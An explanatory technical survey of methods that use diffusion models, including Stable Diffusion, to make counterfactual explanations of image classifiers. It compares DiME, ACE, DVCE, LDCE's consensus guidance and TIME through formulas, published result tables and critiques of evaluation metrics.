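# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers made with pretrained text-to-image diffusion models

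## What is a visual counterfactual, and why make one with a general-purpose image generator?

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited version of an image, changed as little as possible, that the classifier labels differently. By comparing the two images, a person can learn something about what the classifier responds to. The idea comes from work on automated decisions such as loan refusals. With photographs, it is hard to make an edit that people can see and would accept as a real picture, so researchers use generative image models. Earlier methods used a generator trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. Since 2023, several groups have instead used large text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web.

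In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) started with a celebrity portrait that a neural network, the target classifier, had labelled "no smile". They gave Stable Diffusion the portrait and a prompt asking for a photo of a smiling person, and used the classifier's gradient to guide the edit. The edited face, which the classifier labels "smile", is the counterfactual. The change was local, and their face edits generally altered features such as dimples, wrinkles and eye bags.

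Such a picture can reveal which features influence a classifier. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) had already edited faces for the same smile classifier with a different generator, and noticed that the edits added high cheekbones and red cheeks. When they tested these features in real life, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence.

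### The objective, and the way it goes wrong

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused loan applicant what income would have led to approval, without describing the inside of the model at all. They wanted the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. In the notation that Farid and colleagues use for images, this means solving

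$$\arg\min_{x'}\; \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,y') + \lambda_d\, d(x',\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ the candidate edit, $f$ the target classifier and $y'$ the desired label. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when $f$ gives $y'$ a low probability; it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_f(y'|x')$. The second term is the distance from the original, and the two weights set the balance between the terms. Wachter and colleagues used a squared error for the first term and kept raising its weight until the prediction was close enough to the target. For the distance they recommended a scaled L1 norm (a sum of absolute differences) because it tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas a squared distance favors many small changes.

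This objective does not require $x'$ to be possible. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with only three input variables. Their network predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1, and the optimiser returned counterfactuals with race values of 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed this by forcing the variable to 0 or 1, but there is no such simple fix for photographs.

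A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. For each number, the gradient of the loss shows which direction of change lowers the loss. If all the numbers change by an invisible amount in those directions, their negligible effects can add up to flip the label with high confidence, while a person sees the same photo. This is called an adversarial change. It meets the objective very well, since the loss is low and the distance is tiny. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described the adversarial perturbation as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name" and suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They thought that counterfactuals for images would need more research before anyone could rely on them.

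One solution is to explain only adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand such attacks and have gradients that tend to show recognisable parts of objects. But robustness usually reduces accuracy, and people want explanations of the classifier they use. The other solution is to restrict the search to realistic images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard problem as finding the nearest image that flips the label and lies on the data manifold, roughly the set of images that look like real data. Nobody can define this set exactly, so researchers use an image generator to approximate it.

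Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier can have spurious local quirks even among realistic images, so a perfectly realistic edit may still exploit one. They give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where a clear change to the mouth explains more than a smaller, fainter change to unrelated pixels.

### How a diffusion model generates and edits

The generators in question are diffusion models, and the later methods all manipulate the same few quantities. The first is a noisy version of an image,

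$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

In words: fade the clean picture $x_0$ and mix in random static $\epsilon$. The step $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, and $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 along the way, so that only static remains at the end. (Some papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same number.)

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ then learns to guess the static from the mixture. Its training consists of adding known noise to training images and penalising the squared error of the guess. Given a guess, one can solve the first formula for the picture:

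$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

This is the clean estimate. When the noise is high, many pictures are compatible with $x_t$, and the estimate is a blurry average of them. It gets sharper as $t$ decreases. The estimate matters here because most target classifiers were trained only on clean images, and their gradients on noisy ones are close to useless.

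To generate, the model removes noise a little at a time. The usual rule is the step of denoising diffusion implicit models, or DDIM:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) interprets the terms as the predicted clean image, a direction pointing back to the current noisy image, and fresh noise. Each step therefore jumps to the clean estimate and then returns most of the way, to a slightly lower noise level. With $\sigma_t = 0$, each step is deterministic, and the sampler can also skip steps to save time. The deterministic process can also be run in reverse, which is called inversion. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes how inversion recovers, for a given real image, a noise pattern from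 which the generator reproduces that image very accurately.

Many simpler editing methods add only some noise to the photo, then denoise it while steering it towards the wanted class. The part of the original image that survives the noise preserves the layout.

Stable Diffusion does all this in a compressed space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2021) introduced the design. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image into a smaller grid $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the grid back into pixels, $\mathcal{D}(z) \approx x$. The encoder shrinks height and width by a factor $f$. Stable Diffusion uses $f = 8$, so a 256-pixel square becomes a 32 by 32 grid. The autoencoder's training uses a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss to keep its reconstructions sharp and locally realistic. All the formulas above carry over with $z_t$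 in place of $x_t$, and the target classifier receives the decoded clean estimate. The diffusion model handles content and arrangement, while the decoder fills in fine texture. Compression alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's space without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible changes.

### Guidance by a prompt

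The predicted noise has a second meaning, and the sign is easy to get wrong. For a fixed clean image, $x_t$ follows a normal distribution around $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0$, and the gradient of its log-density is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Averaging over the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

*Meta-Learning via Classifier(-free) Diffusion Guidance* (2022) uses the same convention. Predicted noise points away from likely images, and subtracting it moves towards them.

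Now let the network also accept a prompt $c$. Bayes' rule gives $\log p(c|x_t) = \log p(x_t|c) + \log p(c) - \log p(x_t)$. The middle term does not depend on the image, so it drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c|x_t) \approx -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\Big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\Big],$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. On the left stands the gradient of a classifier, the direction that makes the image more "smiling person". The right side needs no classifier, only two noise predictions. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), call this the gradient of an implicit classifier. Their technique exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

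$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

With $\eta = 0$ the model ignores the prompt, with $\eta = 1$ it follows the prompt as it learned to, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. One network can predict both with and without the prompt because it is trained with the prompt randomly blanked out. Ho and Salimans add that the identity holds for exact predictions, and that the difference a trained network computes may not, in general, correspond to any classifier.

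A target classifier can steer the same process. Its loss is a negative log-probability, so $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$ has the same sign and scale as the bracketed difference, and one can add it to the predicted noise or compare it directly with that difference. The scaled gradient estimates how to change the picture so that it counts as the new class according to the target classifier, while the bracketed difference estimates this change according to the generator.

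### Three methods with dataset-specific generators

In 2022 and 2023, two groups found ways to steer a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. Both worked in pixel space, with generators trained on the same kind of images as the classifier.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. The method adds noise to a face up to step 60 of 200, then denoises it under the classifier's guidance. To avoid giving the classifier noisy images, DiME runs all the remaining denoising steps at every step and computes the gradient on the resulting clean face. It then rescales that gradient by $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and applies it to the noisy image, because backpropagating through the full chain would have needed too much memory. In their test, the full method flipped the label for 97.9% of faces, compared with 19.7% when they applied the classifier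 directly to the noisy image.

DiME requires a lot of computation. Jeanneret and colleagues report about 1,800 generator calls per explanation, which fits the roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps of the inner runs. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of calls. They also had to train the generator on the classifier's training images (without needing labels) for 270,000 iterations on five GPUs, even though the faces were only 128 by 128 pixels.

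They also found that increasing the starting noise from 50 to 70 steps raised the share of flipped labels from 92.4% to 99.7%, but the average pixel change grew from 0.041 to 0.048. Every method that starts from partial noise has some version of this trade-off.

The same three researchers reversed the order of operations in their 2023 method, ACE, for adversarial counterfactual explanations. ACE runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the image, but the classifier receives only a filtered copy. The generator makes this copy by adding a little noise to the image and then removing it (5 steps out of 50 on the smaller faces). The filter removes fine-grained adversarial patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. After 50 or so updates, ACE marks the regions that changed most and repaints the image so that everything outside them returns to the original. The amount of computation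 grows with the number of denoising steps times the number of attack updates. Jeanneret and colleagues report about 500 generator iterations per image for ACE and say it is 3.6 times faster than DiME. But each collection of images needed its own generator. For larger faces, they trained one for 120,000 iterations on two GPUs. For driving scenes, they trained another on only the lowest quarter of the noise levels, because a complete model required too much computation. For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could use an existing generator.

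Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE), also relied on an existing ImageNet generator. DVCE gives the classifier a one-step estimate of the clean image, which avoids DiME's inner loops. The paper found that this did not ensure visible changes with ordinary classifiers. With guidance from a standard vision transformer, a ladybug became a "weevil" with 0.99 confidence and hardly any visible change. An adversarial change can therefore pass through a diffusion model.

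Their remedy adds a second, adversarially robust classifier. At each step, if the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30 degrees from the target classifier's, DVCE projects it onto the cone of directions within 30 degrees of the target's. The projected gradient still raises the target classifier's confidence, and it has recognizable visual structure. But the method requires a robust classifier trained on similar data for a similar task, and that classifier also influences the image. Farid and colleagues argue that it has most of the influence. Augustin and colleagues suggested looking for another way to denoise the gradient.

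### What a borrowed generator changes

All three methods need a generator trained on images like those the classifier was trained on. Training one for ImageNet or celebrity faces is expensive but feasible. It may be impossible if the classifier's training images are private, and an outside auditor often has no access to them.

A general-purpose latent diffusion model removes the requirement, at least when its training images cover the subject. Farid and colleagues used one version of Stable Diffusion for ImageNet, faces, pets and flowers. They changed the prompt wording and a few settings between datasets, tuning the settings on 10 to 20 examples. They expected the model to do worse on specialised images, such as biomedical ones, and warned that its social biases could carry over into the explanations.

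A more basic difficulty is that a text-to-image model can add class features without using the classifier being explained. Given the word "smiling", it can draw a smile from what it learned in training. The classifier's label may flip anyway, but the edit would then be a poor explanation of the classifier, however good it looks. Augustin and colleagues avoided this by deliberately choosing a generator with no class information, so that every class feature in the edit had to come from the classifier. Dropping the prompt from a text-to-image model isn't a simple fix, because the prompt is also what makes these generators so easy to apply to a new class.

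### How researchers score the results

A counterfactual should flip the label, stay close to the original and look real. The measures below each cover part of that.

- Flip rate is the share of edited images that the target classifier assigns to the intended class. Papers often compute the other measures on the successful edits only, so a method with a low flip rate may be showing its easy cases.
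- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the two images. Some papers report a sum and others an average, and their numbers don't compare. Latent methods score badly here partly because the decoder redraws fine texture everywhere.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures realism for a whole set of images. It passes real and edited images through a standard network, fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ to each set of features, and computes $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2})$. Lower is better.
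- sFID, or split FID, corrects a bias in this. An edit that leaves most pixels alone resembles its own original, which sits in the comparison set. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore edit one half of the images and compare them with the other half. On smiles in the larger face set, FID was 18.1 for DiME and 3.2 for one variant of ACE, while sFID was 27.7 and 20.2. Much of the apparent lead came from untouched pixels.
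- COUT, for counterfactual transition, measures whether a few pixels do the work. It copies pixels from the edit into the original, most-changed first, and tracks the classifier's probability for both classes. The score is the area under the new class's curve minus the area under the old one's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.
- SimSiam similarity, also written S³, is the cosine similarity between original and edit in the features of SimSiam, a network trained without labels. For scale, random pairs of faces scored 0.43 and ACE's smile edits 0.99.
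- Face verification accuracy is the share of edits that a face-recognition network still matches to the same person, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 as the threshold. Good methods all score close to 100%, so later papers add face similarity, the same cosine without the threshold.
- The mean number of attributes changed counts how many facial attributes, such as lipstick or age, switch according to a separate network. Fewer is supposed to be better.

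Counting the attributes an edit changes can penalize faithful counterfactuals. If a smile classifier relies on lipstick, for example, a faithful counterfactual should change the lipstick, which worsens its score. The DiME paper therefore proposed correlation difference, a metric that compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they correlate in the data's true labels. DiME barely beat an older method on this metric (2.30 against 2.36), though it had clearly beaten the same method on the number of attributes changed.

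None of these metrics reliably detects the original problem, an invisible adversarial change. Such a change flips the label, has a tiny L1 distance, leaves FID and sFID near those of real photographs, and preserves the person's identity and probably every other attribute. It might score poorly on COUT if it is spread thinly over the whole image, but otherwise someone has to look at the pictures to catch it.

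## How does consensus guidance filter the classifier's gradient?

DVCE needed a second, adversarially robust classifier to clean up the target classifier's gradient. Farid and colleagues replaced it with the implicit classifier that every prompted diffusion model already has, which is the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. Their method, latent diffusion counterfactual explanations (LDCE), applies what they call consensus guidance, using the target classifier's gradient only where it points roughly the same way as this difference.

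The paper has two versions, one from 2023 and one that Farid and colleagues published at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition in 2024. The 2024 version revises some results and adds a row without which the main test of the filter is easy to misread.

### The procedure

LDCE starts from a photograph $x$, a target class $y'$ and a condition $c$ that names this class to the generator.

1. Encode the photograph and mix in noise up to step $T$ to get $z_T$. On ImageNet, $T$ is step 191 of 500.
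2. Predict the noise twice, with the condition and without it: $\epsilon_c = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$.
3. Compute the clean estimate from $\epsilon_\varnothing$, the prediction without the condition, and decode it to get an image $\hat x_0$.
4. Give this estimate to the target classifier and take two gradients with respect to $z_t$. One is for the classification loss, $g = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}(f(\hat x_0), y')$. The other is for the L1 distance from the original, $h = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{z_t}\, d(\hat x_0, x)$.
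5. At each position $i$ of the compressed grid, measure the angle $\varphi_i$ between $g_i$ and $(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)_i$.
6. Keep $g_i$ unchanged if $\varphi_i$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$, and otherwise set it to zero. Call the result $\tilde g$.
7. Rescale both gradients and add them to the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \eta\left(\lambda_c\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|_2} + \lambda_d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}\right)\|\epsilon_c\|_2.$$

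8. Take a DDIM step with $\hat\epsilon$ to get $z_{t-1}$, and return to step 2. At the end, decode $z_0$.

Unlike ordinary prompt guidance, LDCE never adds $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ to the prediction. The prompt affects only the angles in step 5 and, through the length of $\epsilon_c$, the overall scale in step 7. Farid and colleagues conclude that only the target classifier and the unprompted generator directly influence the edit. That is correct for the formula, but the prompt's indirect influence is large.

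The noise in step 1 is random, so different seeds give different counterfactuals for the same photograph. The paper recommends looking at several.

The correct sign in step 5 depends on whether $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss or a log-probability. If it is a loss such as cross-entropy, $g$ and $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ both point away from the target class, and the comparison works as written. The 2024 version puts a minus sign in front of the gradient, which is right only if $\mathcal{L}$ is a log-probability. With cross-entropy, that minus sign would make the filter keep cells where the two models disagree.

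### Two generators and their settings

LDCE has a class version and a text version. The class version uses a latent diffusion model that Rombach and colleagues trained on ImageNet, conditioned on an ImageNet label. For an ImageNet classifier, this generator is dataset-specific, so only the text version tests whether a general-purpose generator is good enough.

The text version uses miniSD, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its condition is a sentence: "a photo of a {category name}" for ImageNet, with "a type of flower" or "a type of pet" added for those collections, and "a photo of a smiling person" or similar for faces. Farid and colleagues set $\eta = 2$ throughout and tuned the other settings by hand:

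| Version and images | Threshold $\gamma$ | Starting step $T$ | $\lambda_c$ | $\lambda_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, ImageNet | 45° | 191 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Text, ImageNet | 50° | 191 | 3.95 | 1.2 |
| Text, faces | 55° | 200 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Text, flowers | 45° | 250 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Text, pets | 45° | 191 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The 2024 version uses a threshold of 90° for faces instead of 55°. This is a much weaker requirement, since at 90° the filter removes only cells where the classifier's gradient points against the prompt's direction.

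### One cell at a time

In the text version, the compressed image is a 32 by 32 grid with four channels at each position. The paper describes the filter for patches of any size but uses patches of one position, so the image has 1,024 patches, each a vector of four numbers.

Suppose that in some cell the prompt's direction is $(1,0,0,0)$ and the classifier's gradient is $(1,1,0,0)$. The cosine of the angle is

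$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{2}\cdot 1} = 0.707,$$

so the angle is 45° and the cell just passes. If the gradient is $(0.2,1,0,0)$ instead, the cosine is $0.2/\sqrt{1.04} = 0.196$ and the angle is about 79°. LDCE sets this cell to zero.

The passing cell keeps its whole gradient, including the second component, which is zero in the prompt's direction. With a 45° threshold, up to half of the squared length of a surviving gradient can lie at right angles to the prompt's direction, and with a 50° threshold, up to 59% can. The classifier's gradient can therefore still change a cell in ways the prompt's direction does not. LDCE either keeps a cell's gradient or drops it, whereas DVCE's projection replaces the gradient with a compromise direction.

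In the second cell, the classifier's gradient and the prompt's direction both have a positive first component, but the filter still discards the gradient because most of it lies in a channel where the prompt's direction is zero. This is useful if the second component is adversarial noise, but the filter would also discard a real feature that the classifier uses and the generator does not associate with the word. Farid and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that the mechanism "can suppress the signal of the model under investigation". They found that a feature missing from one counterfactual may appear in another made with a different seed. A shortcut that conflicts with the prompt for every seed could still stay hidden.

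### Where the force goes

Step 7 divides the filtered gradient by its own length. For the text version on ImageNet, the classifier's term is therefore always $2 \times 3.95 = 7.9$ times as long as $\epsilon_c$, however many cells pass the filter. Removing a cell scales up the gradient in the remaining cells.

If the two cells from the example were the whole image, the unfiltered gradient would have length $\sqrt{2 + 1.04} = 1.74$, and the first cell would receive a push of $1.41/1.74 = 0.81$ after rescaling. With the filter, it would receive 1. The difference is bigger in a full grid. If all 1,024 gradients are equally long and 124 pass the filter, each of those 124 cells gets about 2.9 times the push it would get without the filter.

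The prompt therefore determines which cells receive guidance. In each of these cells, the direction still comes from the classifier's gradient, which also determines how the total strength is divided among them. If the gradient is mostly in the background, but only a few cells on the animal agree with the prompt, those few cells receive the full strength. The edit may then change the animal strongly even though the classifier's gradient there was weak.

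Rescaling also discards the gradient's magnitude. The gradient of a cross-entropy loss normally shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, but the rescaled gradient stays at full strength even if the classifier already gives the target class a probability of 0.99. Only the distance term limits the edit, and its strength is also fixed.

### How often would a random gradient pass?

If a gradient has nothing to do with the prompt, some of its cells will still pass by chance. One can calculate how many. Fix the prompt's direction in a cell and draw the gradient at random, with all directions equally likely. In four dimensions, the unit vectors at an angle $\varphi$ from a fixed direction form an ordinary sphere of radius $\sin\varphi$, whose area is proportional to $\sin^2\varphi$. The share of vectors within the threshold is therefore

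$$P(\varphi \le \gamma) = \frac{\int_0^{\gamma}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi} = \frac{\gamma - \sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi},$$

with $\gamma$ in radians. This gives 9.1% at 45°, 12.1% at 50°, 15.6% at 55° and 50% at 90°. On the 1,024-cell grid, pure noise would pass in about 93 cells at 45° and 124 cells at 50°, at every step.

These figures are only a baseline because they assume uniformly random gradients, whereas real gradients have channels that differ in spread and neighbouring cells that are related. The natural comparison would be the share of cells that passed in LDCE's runs, which Farid and colleagues do not report.

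The survivors of pure noise are no longer pure noise, because the filter has selected them for pointing the prompt's way. At a threshold of 50°, their average cosine with the prompt's direction is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\sin^3\gamma}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma - \sin\gamma\cos\gamma)} \approx 0.79,$$

and step 7 then scales them up to full strength. A classifier with meaningless gradients would thus still yield an edit pushed towards the prompt. Farid and colleagues state that their filter, unlike DVCE's robust classifier, can remove features but not add any. This is true of a single cell, where LDCE never changes the direction of the gradient. It is less clearly true of the whole image, since choosing among random directions is itself a way of steering.

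Larger cells would make chance agreement much rarer. With blocks of two by two positions, each vector has 16 numbers, and fewer than 0.1% of random pairs are within 45° of each other. But vectors with many numbers are nearly perpendicular unless they are strongly related, so large cells would also rarely pass the test. When Farid and colleagues compared the whole-image gradients of the target classifier and DVCE's robust classifier over 100 images, about 98% of the pairs were more than 60° apart, so a single 45° test for the whole image would discard nearly everything. Tiny cells let the filter pass part of the gradient at every step, though some of what passes is noise.

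### What the filter changed on ImageNet

Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the target classifier. For each image, they picked the target class at random from the four classes closest to the original in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In the 2023 version of their paper, they report a flip rate of 98.4% and an FID of 21.7 without consensus guidance. With consensus guidance, the flip rate was 83.1% and the FID was 14.0 for the class version of LDCE, compared with 84.4% and 21.0 for the text version.

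On these numbers alone, the filter seems to do almost nothing for the realism of the text version: FID goes from 21.7 to 21.0 while one image in seven stops flipping. But the row without consensus came from the class-conditional generator. The 2024 version of the paper makes this clear by giving each generator its own row:

| Generator | Consensus filter | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
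| Class | No | 21.7 | 27.1 | 98.4% |
| Class | Yes | 14.0 | 19.3 | 83.1% |
| Text | No | 38.0 | 44.2 | 98.5% |
| Text | Yes | 21.0 | 26.5 | 84.4% |

The filter lowers FID by about a third for the class version and by almost half for the text version, but it also lowers the flip rate by 14 or 15 percentage points in each.

Weaker edits score better on FID, so the filter could have improved FID merely by weakening the edits. This looks unlikely for the class version, because the average L1 distance from the original hardly changed (12,337 without the filter, 12,375 with it). The evidence for the text version is mixed. With the filter, the L2 pixel distance rose from 31 to 41, while the distance in an autoencoder's compressed space fell from 42 to 31. Farid and colleagues prefer the second measure because fine texture affects it less. They also report that the filtered text edits cover the variety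 of real photographs better, with a recall of 90% against 82% without the filter.

Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), an outside group, got similar flip rates in *CoLa-DCE*. They ran LDCE on 1,000 ImageNet images and flipped the prediction for 85.1% with a VGG16, 84.6% with a ResNet-18 and 83.3% with a vision transformer. They then changed only how they chose the target class, using the label of the most similar reference image that the classifier labels differently. They judged similarity by the classifier's internal attributions. The flip rates rose to between 91.7% and 95.7%, so some of LDCE's failures seem to come from choosing a target class that is close to the original in meaning but far from it for the classifier.

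The comparison with DVCE changed between the two versions of the paper. In the 2023 version, DVCE had an FID of 23.9 and a flip rate of 84.0%, so both the class and text versions of LDCE looked more realistic at about the same flip rate. In the 2024 version, DVCE's figures are 15.1 and 99.6%. The class version of LDCE still has a slightly better FID, but the text version is worse on both measures. Farid and colleagues advise caution about DVCE's results because its edits look much the same when they use only the robust classifier, without the target classifier. The warning is fair, but a low FID doesn't show that LDCE's edits depend more on the target classifier.

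### Three class pairs against ACE

ACE is slow, so Farid and colleagues compared it with LDCE on a smaller test that Jeanneret and colleagues had designed, with three pairs of similar animals. ACE comes in two variants, which penalise the L1 or the L2 distance. These are the figures from the 2024 version:

| Pair | Method | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sorrel horse | ACE, L1 | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47% |
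| | ACE, L2 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81% |
| | LDCE, class | 93.6 | 113.8 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88% |
| | LDCE, text | 98.1 | 121.7 | 0.71 | −0.21 | 81% |
| Cheetah, cougar | ACE, L1 | 70.2 | 100.5 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 77% |
| | ACE, L2 | 74.1 | 102.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 95% |
| | LDCE, class | 71.0 | 91.8 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 100% |
| | LDCE, text | 89.4 | 110.8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 98% |
| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | ACE, L1 | 93.6 | 156.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 85% |
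| | ACE, L2 | 107.3 | 160.4 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 97% |
| | LDCE, class | 102.3 | 140.0 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 99% |
| | LDCE, text | 121.0 | 161.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 99% |

LDCE does well on COUT and on the flip rate, where the text version matches or beats ACE's better variant in every pair. The text version is weaker on realism, with the worst FID of the four in all three pairs and the worst sFID in two. The 2023 version gave lower FIDs for the zebra pair, 84.2 for the class version and 82.4 for the text version.

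The 2024 paper says that both versions of LDCE are consistently better than ACE except on FID. For the text version, this is hard to reconcile with the sFID column. The claim also depends on how one interprets S³. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced it as a measure of closeness, so higher was better. Farid and colleagues found that it falls as the flip rate rises (a rank correlation of −0.83) and treated lower as better, because a lower score means more visible change. Their interpretation is reasonable in that an adversarial change would score almost 1, but a method that replaces the whole picture would also score low.

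The choice affects their average ranks. If lower S³ is better, the text version has average ranks of 2.5, 2.6 and 2.3 in the three pairs. Under the original reading, with everything else the same, its average ranks are 3.1, 3.2 and 2.9, and it comes last of the four in every pair. The class version does well under both readings.

### Do the numbers show that the filter removes adversarial changes?

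The filter is meant to prevent adversarial changes, which FID can't detect. The runs without consensus had high FIDs, and Farid and colleagues describe the unfiltered edits as blurry and unrealistic, so the visible problem was poor image quality. The drop in flip rate is also ambiguous. In those 14 or 15 cases out of 100, the filter may have blocked either adversarial flips or features that the classifier really uses.

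The paper does not report two simple controls that would help. One is to zero the same number of cells at random, rescale the rest and see whether FID improves just as much. The other is to lower $\lambda_c$ in the unfiltered runs until the flip rate falls to 84%, then compare FID at that rate. The paper's list of tuned settings covers only the versions with the filter.

A more direct test is to show each edited image to other classifiers trained on the same data. If the image really shows the target class, the others should mostly agree, whereas an adversarial change made for one network will often fail on the rest. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, had already applied this test to DVCE's angle-based projection. When they explained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with the projection, 95% of the edits flipped its label,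 and four other classifiers assigned between 28% and 54% of the edits to the target class. Without the projection, the flip rate fell only to 83%, but the other classifiers assigned just 1% to 20% of the edits to the target class.

Väth and colleagues also explained a network with random weights. None of the edits changed that network's label, but the other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of them to the target class. The random network cannot have contributed the target-class features, so the robust classifier must have. Testing a random network is essential for a prompted generator. If the prompt alone determined the edit, LDCE could still easily pass the check with other classifiers, since every classifier would recognize a well-drawn sorrel horse. The calculation for random gradients suggests that LDCE would also produce some class features for a random network, but neither version of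 the LDCE paper includes this experiment or the check with other classifiers.

In the 2024 paper, Farid and colleagues tested which regions of a counterfactual matter to the classifier. They replaced one region of 64 by 64 pixels at a time with the same region of the original image and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. In the two images they show, a kite (the bird) turned into a rooster and a poodle turned into a Dalmatian, the important regions coincided with the visible changes. This is useful evidence for those two images, but a region of that size can contain both a visible change and an adversarial one, and the test can't separate them.

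Motzkus and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an adversarial signal is unlikely to get through, because it would have to appear in the gradients of both the classifier and the generator and then survive the decoder. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee". The argument assumes that agreement between the two models is informative, but with four numbers per cell, roughly a tenth of the cells agree by chance.

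There is better evidence on the related question of how much of an LDCE edit the classifier needs. In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to scanned documents such as letters and memos, using a generator they trained on documents. They used the same filter, at 45° and with cells of one position, because direct guidance had produced adversarial examples in preliminary experiments. They also ran LDCE for three classifiers on three collections, and it flipped the labels of between 77.5% and 98.8% of the images, often with visible artefacts. Then they pasted patches of the original document back into the edit one at a time, keeping each patch if the label stayed flipped and the classifier's confidence did not fall too far.

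This removed between 54% and 70% of the total pixel change from LDCE's edits without losing any flips. Some of the removed change was surely texture that the decoder had redrawn. But in one edit from a letter to a memo, their own close variant of LDCE had changed the title, header and signature, and the new header alone was enough to flip the label. The gradient filter had let through changes to the title and signature that were not needed to flip the label. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for photographs. In its example from a recent method, turning a jay into a bulbul changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a person cannot tell which of these changes flipped the label.

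## How can learned text tokens explain a classifier whose inner workings are hidden?

Consensus guidance requires the target classifier's gradient, as do DiME, ACE and DVCE. An outsider often can't compute it, for example when a company offers its classifier only as an online service that takes an image and returns a label. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME for this situation. TIME uses the classifier to sort a large set of images by predicted class, learns a new "word" for each class from them, and edits a photograph by swapping one word for the other in Stable Diffusion's prompt.

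TIME does not need access to the classifier's inner workings, but it does need many images. Jeanneret and colleagues used the classifier's whole training set, though without its labels. *Global Counterfactual Directions*, which presents a competing black-box method, criticises this requirement. TIME gets its labels from the classifier itself, so another large collection of similar images might also work, but the TIME paper does not test this.

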